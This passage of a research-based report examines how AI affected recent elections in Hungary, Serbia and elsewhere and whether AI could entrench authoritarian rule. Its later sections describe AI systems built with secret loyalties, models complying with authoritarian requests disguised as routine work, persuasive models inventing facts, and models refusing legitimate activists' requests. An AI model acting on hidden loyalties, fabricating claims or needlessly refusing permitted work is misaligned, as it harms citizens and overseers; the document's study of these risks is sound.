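The opposition used AI much less. A news outlet linked to the Democratic Coalition posted six realistic AI videos that mocked Hungarians living abroad for voting for Orbán. Each got between 141,000 and 330,000 views. Magyar's own campaign used little AI content, according to *Breaking the Spell*, a review published 100 days after the election.

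### Did the videos change votes?

In late March 2026, the pollster Medián telephoned 1,000 Hungarian adults for Political Capital. Of these, 73 percent said they had seen political videos on social media that they believed were AI-made or manipulated. Among those who had, 52 percent had at times been unsure whether a video was real, and 37 percent, or about a quarter of all respondents, had believed one and later learned that it was fake. Other people must have been fooled without ever finding out, and surveys cannot measure how many by asking them.

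Among Tisza supporters, 88 percent said they had seen such videos, compared with 53 percent of Fidesz supporters. The videos may have mostly reached people who had already decided against Orbán. Alternatively, because the question asked about videos that respondents *believed* were AI-made, Fidesz supporters may have seen just as many but taken more of them for real. Fidesz supporters rated their own ability to spot fakes at 3.2 out of 5, while Tisza supporters rated theirs above 4.

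Ninety percent of respondents called the political use of such videos entirely unacceptable. Krekó and colleagues consider this a key reason why the videos were only partly successful. The survey result is weak evidence for that explanation, because people can disapprove of a video and still be frightened by it. Demény and colleagues cite research in which deepfakes kept influencing people who had been told the videos were fake.

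Political Capital has drawn two different conclusions from the election. Shortly after the vote, it took Fidesz's 36 percent share of the domestic vote as a sign that the campaign had a significant impact. In a later study, it concluded that the AI videos mainly reinforced existing partisan attitudes without winning much new support. The second conclusion fits the surveys better, since most Hungarians outside Fidesz's base rejected the party's claims about the war. But neither conclusion rests on a comparison between people who saw the videos and similar people who didn't. The district near Budapest might allow such a comparison because the two anonymous pages targeted only that district, but their effect would be hard to separate from that of the other deceptive advertisements there.

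The videos did not solve Fidesz's problem of getting people's attention. In the final week, its politicians posted about two and a half times as much as Tisza's and received around 3.5 million fewer reactions. AI makes it easy to produce more posts, but Fidesz already had plenty.

Slovakia's 2023 election is the one people most often cite as an election AI may have swung. Two days before the vote, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of Progressive Slovakia seemed to discuss buying votes. Robert Fico's party led by 0.5 to 1.5 points in the last polls and won by almost five. Demény and colleagues treat the difference as a sign of the recording's impact, but polls often miss by that much without any deepfake, and voters can change their minds late for other reasons.

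### The sex tape that never appeared

When Magyar accused Fidesz of preparing to blackmail him with a secret bedroom recording, his supporters made AI memes of Orbán in bed with Vladimir Putin, Orbán with Donald Trump, and other pairs. The recording never came out. Scheppele argues that by then nobody could have told a real video from the AI memes.

This is an example of what the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". As convincing fakes become common, politicians can more easily dismiss genuine recordings as fake. In Magyar's case, a real recording would have appeared among hundreds of invented ones, and many people would have assumed it was another joke.

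Scheppele probably overstates how hard it would have been to tell a real tape from the memes. The memes were obvious jokes about famous men, and a long recording from a room Magyar had already identified would have been easier to verify. Magyar had admitted being in that room with his girlfriend, so he could hardly have denied everything. The memes may have helped him more by making the subject ridiculous. It is impossible to know whether they stopped anyone from releasing a tape, or whether a usable tape existed.

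In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of real political scandals, followed by different responses from the politician. Claiming that the story was false helped politicians when the scandal was reported in text, but helped little when it appeared on video. The experiments took place before AI could make realistic video cheaply, so people may be more likely to doubt video now.

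Three days before Turkey's presidential election of May 2023, Muharrem İnce, who was polling at only a few percent, withdrew after an alleged sex tape circulated online, even though he said it was a deepfake made with footage from a pornographic website. He had faced months of pressure to stop splitting the opposition vote, so the tape may not have been his only reason. But unlike Magyar, he was responding to material that people had already seen.

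### Serbia and Turkey

In Serbia, 56 Facebook pages attacked the Student List and opposition politicians. Most were created on 9 and 10 September 2026, just as the authorities called the election. The pages had AI-made profile pictures and harmless-sounding names such as "The smell of grandma's yard", and they published more than 800 short videos. Some of the videos had millions of views, although each page had only a few dozen followers. The BBC reported this in an investigation that Oslobođenje republished as *Obmanjujuće političke reklame u Srbiji sa rumunskim vezama* (2026).

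Many of the videos showed a presenter who seemed to be reading from a teleprompter. The faces looked real, but the voices and gestures seemed unnatural to Serbian speakers, and one woman had a different voice in each of her three videos. The BBC text describes these signs but doesn't say that AI made the presenters, while tportal's *BBC razotkrio mrežu spletki u Srbiji* (2026) calls the clips AI videos. It seems likely that AI was used, though videos of real actors with dubbed voices would show some of the same signs.

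Before the election, the BBC had traced about 5,500 euros of spending on the advertisements. By November it had traced more than 160,000 euros, all paid in Romanian lei, and Meta had removed at least 441 advertisements, some of which promoted Vučić's party, according to Oslobođenje's *Rumunska veza* (2026). Meta reveals the spending on an unlabelled advertisement only after removing it, so the true total may be higher. Most of the buyers are still unknown, but a Romanian marketing firm paid for at least three of the advertisements. The firm had worked for Victor Ponta, a former Romanian prime minister who became an honorary adviser to Vučić in 2016. Ponta denies any involvement, as Nicolau (2026) reports in *BBC*.

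*Kampanja protiv Srdanovića* (Vukajlović, Mašina, 2026) reports that AI clips and bot accounts also targeted Ilija Srdanović, the professor at the head of the Student List. Stefan Janjić of the fact-checking site FakeNews Tragač said in the same article that he had never seen so much disinformation in a campaign, but had expected more AI content. He added that AI images had become harder to recognise, so he may have missed some. He also saw people dismiss genuine recordings as AI, which means that oppositions are not the only ones who can benefit from the liar's dividend.

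The students won despite these videos, but again there is no measure of how they would have done without them.

The best-known fake in Turkey's 2023 election was made without AI. At a rally that May, President Erdoğan played a video in which leaders of the outlawed PKK appeared to join in Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu's campaign song. Fact-checkers found that someone had combined Kılıçdaroğlu's advertisement with unrelated PKK footage. Ordinary editing was enough because government-friendly television had been telling viewers the same thing for months. A ruler with that much airtime may gain little from more realistic fakes.

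### What persuasion experiments have found

Two large studies published in December 2025 provide much better evidence about AI's effect on opinions, though neither took place inside a campaign organisation. Both tested chatbot conversations rather than videos.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in Britain talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared those the AI had tried to persuade with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a short message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained.

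The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than a point. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and the most effective instructions, which told it to use many facts, raised it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive combination moved people by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who initially disagreed.

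These gains in persuasiveness came with a loss of accuracy. About 30 percent of the factual claims in the most persuasive set-up were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. A model that has to produce many facts quickly seems to run out of accurate ones and invent more. A campaign willing to lie could skip the fact-checking that an honest one would have to do.

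*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested how conversations with an AI model affect support for real candidates, by randomly assigning people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

| Election | Participants | Effect on people who favoured the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
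| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The models persuaded people mostly with facts and evidence, and were much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using any. In all three countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

The American result may be the best guide to an election against a long-serving ruler, because Americans had known Donald Trump for years and had heard most of the arguments about him. Hungarians knew Orbán at least as well. Voters know less about a new challenger, which suggests that AI would be more useful for shaping early opinions of someone like Magyar, whether for or against him, than for changing minds about the incumbent.

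### Why the effect may shrink in a campaign

The participants in these studies were paid to take part, so they kept reading. Most voters would not spend several minutes arguing with a party's chatbot. Suppose a campaign has a 10-point effect on the people it talks to, persuades 5 percent of voters to have the conversation, and 40 percent of the effect lasts until polling day. The average effect on the electorate is then:

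10 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.2 points

That could have mattered in the first Istanbul vote of 2019, which Ekrem İmamoğlu won by less than 0.2 percentage points, but not in Hungary or Serbia in 2026. Also, the people who agree to talk may already like the party.

In the experiments, each person heard an AI argue for only one candidate, but in an election both sides can use AI. If both campaigns talk to the same voters and are equally persuasive, their effects should largely cancel out. Each side may still feel compelled to pay for the technology, because it would lose votes if only its rival used it. In an unfair election, the effects would not fully cancel out wherever the ruler can reach more people than the opposition can.

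*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tries to account for the cost of reaching voters. In experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with traditional methods. But they found traditional campaigning much easier to expand, because it was hard to get people to talk to the chatbot.

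All three studies used models much weaker than the best available in late 2026. Stronger models may well persuade better, but that alone would not make more voters willing to listen.

### Facial recognition and protest

The strongest evidence on surveillance comes from China, where the ruling party does not have to win national elections. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman combined news records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

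It is harder to show that the cameras reduced protest. Places that buy cameras expect unrest, so comparing places with many and few cameras would be misleading. The researchers used the weather instead. People are more likely to protest in good weather, which no local government controls. In places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition technology, weather that usually favours protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This suggests that the technology suppressed protest, although places with more cameras may also have tightened control in other ways. The unrest data come from news reports, so part of the difference may reflect governments getting better at keeping protest out of the news.

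The companies that won government contracts also benefited. They produced about 49 percent more software products over the next two years, for government and commercial customers, so government spending on repression helped pay for better technology.

Police can also use facial recognition to identify someone after a protest, when they no longer have the protection of a crowd. In August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police traced and detained him a few days later. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had used facial recognition and ruled that Russia had violated his rights.

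A ruler who must win votes has two problems that China's leaders do not. Cameras can identify people in a square but can't show how they vote in a booth, so people too frightened to protest can still vote against the ruler. Surveillance that people notice can also give them a reason to vote against the ruler.

In March 2025 Orbán's government passed a law that allowed the authorities to ban the Budapest Pride march and use facial recognition to identify people who attended. In June more than 100,000 people marched anyway, making it the largest Pride in the country's history, and the police later said they would not penalise participants. The threat of identification may have lost its force because so many people ignored it together. The government lost the election ten months later, but the march probably did not decide the result, and the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, had stayed away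 from it.

This was one march in an EU member state with independent news outlets, so it doesn't show that facial recognition generally fails in competitive authoritarian regimes. A ruler who quietly used it to find organisers, instead of announcing it publicly, might benefit more and provoke less anger.

### How oppositions and observers have used AI

AI has also helped people look for fraud. *The Fingerprints of Fraud* (Cantú 2019) examined more than 50,000 images of tally sheets from Mexico's 1988 presidential election, which the PRI officially won after the authorities stopped publishing results on election night. Cantú labelled some sheets by hand as altered or clean and used them to train a neural network, which found signs of alteration on about a third of the sheets. Alterations were more common where the opposition had no representative at the polling station, which supports the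 Malaysian opposition's effort to put an agent at every ballot box.

Cantú's results came three decades too late to help the losing candidate. An opposition needs an answer within hours, and the best recent example did not depend on AI. After Venezuela's 2024 election, the Associated Press analysed nearly 24,000 images of tally sheets that the opposition had published. Ordinary software could read the results from a code on each sheet. After the authorities removed those codes in 2025, volunteers would have had to read the printed numbers from photographs.

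AI can read photographed tally sheets quickly, but its mistakes could discredit an honest count. Officials or observers can catch many of these mistakes by checking that the votes for all the candidates plus the invalid ballots equal the number of ballots cast. If the program reads 310 as 810, the totals won't match, and a person can look at the photograph. This check also flags sheets that officials filled in badly, but not sheets they falsified with numbers that add up.

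Opposition parties and independent news outlets have used AI to keep speaking publicly despite arrests and the threat of arrest. Before Pakistan's election of February 2024, the party of Imran Khan, the imprisoned former prime minister, used an AI copy of his voice to deliver speeches from notes he had approved. Candidates he backed won more seats than any party, but his opponents formed the government. After Venezuela's 2024 election, independent news outlets used two AI-generated presenters, El Pana and La Chica, to read the news so that the authorities could not arrest a journalist for appearing on screen. Neither case shows that AI won votes or protected anyone from prison for long.

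## Would AI-entrenched rule remove the conditions for an opposition victory?

Under AI-entrenched rule, AI does so much of the persuading, watching, administering and enforcing that voters can no longer remove the ruler. No country is ruled this way as of late 2026. Whether this could happen depends partly on what the ruler uses AI for.

AI can help a ruler's staff, as it helped Fidesz's side make videos, but people still give and carry out each order, and any of them can refuse. AI can also replace staff. A ruler who uses it to write the news, review surveillance reports and choose whom to arrest has fewer people to keep loyal.

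AI systems could also be built to keep enforcing a past majority's choice after voters change their minds. This is entirely hypothetical, but it would not require fraud. Suppose a popular ruler wins 55 percent of the vote and enough seats to write a new constitution. The constitution puts AI systems in charge of the police, the tax office and the voter register, with instructions to enforce it regardless of any new orders. Eight years later, 60 percent of voters want something else. Orbán also wrote a constitution, but people run Hungary's state offices, and they can follow Péter Magyar's amendments. AI systems built to ignore amendments would not, and even the ruler who installed them might be unable to change them.

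The ruler's staff do not need better technology to benefit from AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, finds that merged databases, excessive trust in automation and weak oversight can all support authoritarian practices, even when the AI is neither advanced nor accurate.

The oppositions that won could coordinate, get some news to voters and check the vote count. Enough officials and soldiers could refuse orders, and the ruler still needed citizens' work, taxes and consent. AI threatens some of these five conditions much more than others.

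### Coordination among rivals

The East German secret police had about 91,000 employees in 1989, in a country of 16 million, partly because people had to read what it collected. If 8 million adults each send 40 messages a day and an employee can read 5,000 in a shift, reading everything takes 64,000 employees. A few technicians could do the same work with a language model and a lot of computing power. The ruler could use the results to learn which two parties were about to make a pact, and which politician to bribe or prosecute first.

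AI could already do this reading in late 2026. Getting the messages is harder, because several popular apps encrypt them so that only the sender and recipients can read them. The police would have to get into someone's phone or recruit a member of the group.

The winning oppositions also did not rely heavily on secrecy. Magyar held his rallies in public, and 15 Serbian parties and movements announced on a single day that they would not run. A ruler who learns of such plans early still needs prosecutors and judges to stop them. Turkey's government, for example, prosecuted a mayor over an electoral pact. So surveillance threatens coordination mainly where the courts already obey the ruler.

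AI tools can also refuse to help people organise. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in details such as the country. Models from Chinese developers refused more often when the request concerned China. They were also less likely to help with collective action than with expressing an opinion, even when the action was peaceful and supported the government. This resembles Chinese censorship, which tolerates some criticism but suppresses calls to gather.

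A ruler elsewhere could demand similar limits from every AI service in the country. For now this would inconvenience an opposition more than stop it, since Otpor organised 120 branches without any AI. The limits would matter more if people came to rely on AI to write, translate and plan. Even then, an opposition could run an uncensored model on its own computers, or try to get around a censored one's limits. Liu and colleagues found that the models that refused most often were not the hardest to get around.

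### News from outside the ruler's control

Flooding the internet with propaganda is already easy. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and Neudert (2026) tested 17 models using material from more than 2,100 real influence operations linked to authoritarian states. Most of the models could be used for such operations at least some of the time. But more posts do not guarantee more attention, as Fidesz found in 2026.

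A ruler would gain more by controlling the AI assistant people ask about the news than by controlling a newspaper, whose readers can see that a rival paper tells the story differently. A person who asks an assistant why a hospital closed gets one answer. Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that models developed in China refused political questions substantially more often than models from elsewhere.

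Such restrictions may also affect people in other countries. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* tested models from an address in Australia, requesting politically critical material about five countries that punish criticism of the authorities and five that do not. The models refused 34 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and 14 percent of requests about the others.

To remove this condition, a ruler would have to control the AI assistants people use and close off the alternatives. China shows that a state with its own platforms can come close to this. Hungarians and Serbians mostly used foreign platforms, which their governments could not have blocked without angering their own supporters. Outlets funded by readers' donations can counter this control, as can village rallies, where speakers address crowds directly.

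### A count that people can check

AI makes false evidence easier to produce. Venezuela's government published no tally sheets of its own in 2024. With current image tools, it could have published thousands of false ones with signatures. Foreign governments and journalists would then have had two sets to compare, and some Venezuelans would have concluded that nobody could know who won.

An opposition can prepare for this by having several witnesses photograph each sheet and immediately publishing a digital fingerprint of every photograph. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone alters the picture. Publishing it proves that the photograph existed on election night, but not that the sheet recorded the count correctly. Witnesses from rival parties who are willing to testify about the same count can help to show that.

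AI could do more damage before polling day by choosing which voters to remove from the register so that the deletions look like ordinary errors. Observers can still compare the register with a random sample of residents if the authorities let them see it.

This condition looks like the hardest of the five for AI to remove. When people count paper ballots in front of party representatives, no software can change what they saw. A ruler would have to replace the public count with machines that leave no paper record, and voters would notice. But proof of victory did not put Venezuela's winner in office, because the army stood by the loser.

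### Officials and soldiers who can refuse

The best-known argument that AI could remove the need for cooperation comes from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*. Anyone who has tried to seize power, or keep it illegally, has needed soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens to go along. If AI can do their work, their refusal no longer matters. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways a small group could exploit this:

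- A leader could openly replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into AI systems that appear to serve everyone.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson is worried about established democracies and AI companies as well as autocrats, and he also explains the argument in an interview, Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Open replacement seems the most relevant danger here, because a ruler who already controls the state can order new systems without hiding them. Secret loyalty would matter more after he lost. Magyar can dismiss an official he discovers is still working for Orbán, but a new government might never discover that the software running its police still favoured the old ruler.

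Nobody has built the AI systems this argument depends on. Judging by past cases, they would have to replace the people who can refuse to cooperate with a ruler. In Serbia in 2000, miners went on strike, police backed away and generals refused orders. Current AI could do the work of Milošević's newsreaders, but it could not yet replace the miners or the riot police.

| Work | People who stopped cooperating, or could have | How far AI could replace them in late 2026 |
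|---|---|---|
| Persuading | Ukrainian journalists who rejected the president's written orders in 2004 | Mostly, though viewers may not trust or watch the result |
| Watching | Serbian policemen who got to know the activists they questioned | Partly. Software can find people, but someone has to detain them |
| Administering | Officials who sign tally sheets, and judges who hear complaints | Much of the paperwork, although the law usually still requires a person to decide |
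| Enforcing | The Serbian police and Ukraine's army | Very little. Drones can watch and kill, but arresting or holding back a crowd takes people |

The last column is an estimate, since no government has tried to run a police force this way. It suggests that complete replacement is still some time away, though a ruler does not need it.

Suppose a ruler has 30,000 police and soldiers near the capital, and a fifth of them, or 6,000, would obey any order. If holding the capital takes 15,000, he falls. If cameras, drones and automated planning reduce the number needed to 5,000, he stays, even though no more of them would obey any order than before. He can also afford to pay 5,000 people better than 15,000, and can choose them more carefully.

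AI could also make refusal less likely by helping the ruler watch his own officers. Ukraine's opposition could talk quietly to army officers before the 2004 election, while Venezuela's military counter-intelligence kept a close watch on the country's officers. Software that scanned officers' messages and flagged who had started meeting whom would make such surveillance much easier. This is probably the first way AI could prevent defection, since it requires no robots, only data that armies already have or could demand.

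Replacing people with AI also changes the chance that enough of a ruler's forces will refuse his orders. Suppose he needs at least 12 of his 20 police units to obey, and each human unit has a 40 percent chance of obeying, independently of the others. The chance that enough of them obey is about 6 percent. If copies of a single AI model run all 20 units and always make the same choice, the chance is 40 percent. If the chance of obeying is 80 percent instead, the ruler is better off with human units, because the chance that enough obey is 99 percent with them and 80 percent with the copies.

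Identical copies of an AI would therefore help a ruler only if most human officers would refuse his orders; otherwise he would be safer with people. Human officers also tend to refuse together, because they watch one another. But a general can gauge his officers' mood and be persuaded by a friend. Opponents can also appeal to his family or offer him an amnesty, which they can't do with an AI.

The ruler would still need some people, including the technicians who maintain the AI systems and the engineers who keep the power on. With fewer of them, the ruler could watch them more closely, but each would matter more. A single administrator who shut down the drones at the right moment could achieve what took an army division in Kyiv.

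### A ruler who needs his people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument that does not depend on anyone planning to seize power. It argues that elections are only part of what makes states serve their citizens. States also need people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave governments a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need people to staff the police. If AI does the work, produces the tax revenue and guards the buildings, governments have less reason to serve their citizens.

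Their main historical parallel is the rentier state, which relies on income from oil or similar sources. Because such a government does not depend on taxing its citizens, it can ignore more of their demands and use that income to keep the army and the elite loyal.

The less a government depends on taxes from workers, the less revenue it loses when they strike. If taxes on workers provide 80 percent of its revenue and half of them stop working for a month, it loses 40 percent of that month's revenue. If taxes on AI companies provide 80 percent and taxes on workers only 20, the same strike loses it 10 percent. Strikers also have power when a country needs what they produce, as Serbia needed the Kolubara miners' coal in 2000.

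Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be well off and still vote, but politicians and AI systems settle most questions without needing the public. In absolute disempowerment, the state may stop protecting even basic freedoms. Relative disempowerment could be harder to oppose, because crime might fall and services might improve even as votes mattered less.

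This condition is the furthest from disappearing. Removing it would take AI that did most of a country's work, including physical work, and in late 2026 governments still depend heavily on people's wages and spending. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all depend on uninterrupted technological progress. Economic dependence has also been less decisive than the argument implies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote, as Orbán did in 2022 with an extra month's pension.

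Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners benefit from a system that younger people's work sustains. If nobody's work were needed, a ruler would lose little by ignoring or cancelling an election. The Norwegian case suggests, more narrowly, that losing economic leverage is most dangerous where courts and parties are already weak, as they tend to be in competitive authoritarian regimes.

### Rulers who believe their own propaganda

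AI might also weaken rulers. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that autocrats lack the critics, free press and honest elections that show democratic leaders when they are wrong, and may hope that AI can replace these checks. But a system trained on censored news and frightened people's answers learns what people dare to say. Its output then repeats the ruler's own beliefs and makes them seem objective.

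Orbán's defeat offers some support. Demeny and Krekó argue that much of the governing camp came to believe its own years of claims that he was uniquely competent and the opposition was weak. They say Fidesz therefore failed to recognise Tisza's appeal and kept repeating a message about war that had stopped working. But they are judging from outside, and politicians who sound confident in public may be worried in private. Independent polls showing Tisza ahead were also freely available. Demeny and Krekó say the party was misled by its own media, and they do not blame AI.

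*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* offers a theoretical model of why such mistakes get worse. Repression makes a ruler safer now but increases what he stands to lose if he falls. He therefore chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones, and they let him make bad decisions. AI could add to this problem if it flattered him. But a good AI adviser might be both obedient and competent, which would free him from having to choose.

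Better information would not necessarily make a ruler more moderate. Cambodia's authorities dissolved the main opposition party after the government's own survey had shown the party gaining support. A ruler who could estimate opinion from private messages might act even earlier.

Rulers' delusions about public opinion have helped oppositions mostly by leading rulers to take risks, such as calling a vote that they then lose. But Lukashenka underestimated Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya and still kept his office, because the police obeyed him. So this objection is strong while a ruler depends on people who may desert him after a surprise defeat. It is weak once machines do the enforcing, because a ruler who is completely wrong about public opinion can still have a police force that works.

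*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because machines that don't fear punishment cannot be truly loyal and because automation will leave rulers with many redundant, angry citizens. However, a ruler needs obedience more than loyalty, and the opposition cannot win machines over with promises of reward. Angry citizens also threaten the ruler only if they can still stop something he needs.

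A more serious possibility is that the AI might disobey the ruler. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* observes that anyone who used AI to take power would have to trust it, because he could not easily also use people to keep it under control. This should worry a ruler, but it would hardly help the opposition, because if he lost control of his AI, control would not pass to the voters.

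### AI on both sides, and suppliers abroad

Oppositions can use AI too, for example to read tally sheets or to speak for a leader in prison. Equal access to the same models would help them coordinate, publish and check the count. It would help them much less with enforcement, because they have no police, tax records or cameras to connect the models to, so equal access can still favor the side that controls the state.

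Most competitive authoritarian rulers govern countries that make neither the best AI models nor the chips that run them, so a foreign company or government can cut off their access. Fidesz faced a similar loss when Meta and Google stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union. But a company cannot withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and a foreign patron may supply what others refuse. In 2020 Vladimir Putin offered Lukashenka a police reserve. A future patron could offer surveillance systems and drones run by operators abroad, who would have no relatives among the protesters.

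The clearest recent case of a supplier's refusal began in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense demanded access to Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance (Abiri 2026, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*). In March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

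Courts then reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. In August, a judge in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation, according to Kelley's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's concern that restricted models might shut down during important military operations.

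The dispute shows that a company can refuse a powerful government, but that refusing may achieve little. Even the August ruling left the Pentagon free to use another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*. Abiri adds that the military kept using Claude during strikes on Iran, despite a government-wide ban, because the model was too integrated to remove quickly. A ruler with obedient courts could punish a domestic company much more easily.

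### Models that refuse to help

If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, it might also refuse orders, as they sometimes have. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, shares Davidson and colleagues' premise that illegitimate power has historically needed "many hands". It says Claude should think of itself as one of those hands and refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

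The document contains an absolute ban on helping anyone seek "unprecedented and illegitimate degrees of absolute societal, military, or economic control". In less extreme cases, the model should use judgement and consider whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether courts, elections and the press can still check that power, and whether they are acting openly. The examples of illegitimate conduct include election fraud, persecuting journalists and postponing required elections indefinitely.

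In March 2026, Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five leading models on 138 scenarios based on authoritarian methods. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted every direct request, and Google's resisted most. xAI's Grok complied with half, and the Chinese model DeepSeek with nearly 80 percent. But in one kind of test, where the request looked like routine technical work, all five complied almost every time. The companies have since released newer models, so the scores are probably out of date.

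*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with short requests for help that didn't specify a method. It distinguished between gaining power at nobody's expense, reducing someone else's power, and taking power from someone else.

| Request | Average share refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Reduce another party's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from another party | 23.6% |
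| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models became more cautious as more people stood to lose, which is encouraging, but on average they still helped more often than not when a whole society would have lost power. A ruler needs only one capable model that complies, so averages are a poor guide to what he could get. The average refusal rate across all requests, including control requests about other things, ranged from 1.3 percent for one model to 35.2 percent for another.

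Refusal can also protect the ruler. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even rules imposed by an illegitimate authority. An activist who wants to hold a banned march could get the same refusal as a fraudster. Martorell and colleagues detected no effect of the user's existing power within any single type of request, and only a modest effect when they combined the types. A model may therefore treat a challenger almost as warily as an incumbent.

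It is also hard to say which requests are illegitimate. Orbán won elections, and parliament passed the law under which police could ban the Budapest Pride march, so it is unclear whether a model should have helped the police enforce it. A model that refuses to help a government remove judges would have obstructed Orbán, but it might now obstruct Magyar, who wants to remove Orbán's appointees. Hall sets out the democratic objection that private companies should not decide which orders of an elected government are acceptable. This objection is weaker where a ruler has rigged the elections that give him his authority, but a model would also have to judge whether he had rigged them.

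Competitive authoritarian rulers usually extend their control in steps, such as buying a television station and then changing an election law, and each step may be legal. The absolute ban in Anthropic's document applies only to flagrant cases, so it would seldom cover such steps. But the document also says that laws may change in ways that make dangerous concentrations of power more likely, and that support for checks and balances need not depend on the law. It is unclear whether a model could recognise a pattern of such steps from one small task.

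The document also has limits as a safeguard. Abiri notes that it covers Anthropic's general models and not necessarily those built for the military, where refusal might matter most. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, notes that the company can easily change it, although he thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend. An article in Lawfare objects to the name, arguing that a real constitution limits rulers on behalf of the people they govern.

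### Safeguards and their weak points

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards, including audits for secret loyalties and rules against using AI for coups. The table lists others that follow from the conditions for an opposition victory.

| Safeguard | What it could prevent | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Train models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power | A ruler using the best models against voters | He can use a more compliant model or retrain an open one |
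| Audit government AI for secret loyalties, especially after a change of government | A beaten ruler keeping influence through software | Auditors need full access, and a clever design may escape them |
| Buy police and army systems from several independent developers | One company or official controlling everything | The ruler's friends may own all the suppliers |
| Require a named person to approve arrests, the use of force and removals from the voter register | The disappearance of people who can refuse | People may approve whatever the system suggests, and the ruler may choose them |
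| Make AI systems' authority expire unless a newly elected parliament renews it | Enforcement of a past majority's choice against the present one | A parliament that the ruler controls will renew it |
| Keep paper ballots and a public count | Invisible changes to the result | Proof of victory does not make a ruler leave |

Some of these safeguards work against one another. Buying from several developers prevents one company from deciding who governs, but it also makes a company that refuses an improper order easier to replace. If a ruler had five suppliers, and each independently had a 90 percent chance of refusing, there would be about a 41 percent chance that at least one agreed. Refusals would have more effect if all the suppliers followed the same rule, but that again raises the problem of who writes the rule.

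Requiring human approval looks the most useful of these measures in the near term, because it preserves the kind of refusal that has worked before. But the power to approve would have to be spread across enough people. If one minister can approve 10,000 arrests with a single signature, the ruler can comply with the law and still need only that minister's cooperation. Limiting how many arrests or drones one officer may authorise would keep more people involved, but would be somewhat slower.

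Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the slower loss of influence they describe. They also say that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient system can still make citizens unnecessary.

Nearly all these safeguards require a government to limit itself, and a ruler who already intends to stay in power will not adopt them. The best time to adopt them is probably just after an opposition has won. Magyar could use his two-thirds majority to put a requirement for human approval into Hungary's constitution while people still run its police. A later government with two-thirds of the seats could remove the requirement, but it would have to do so openly, before it had machines that could replace the police.
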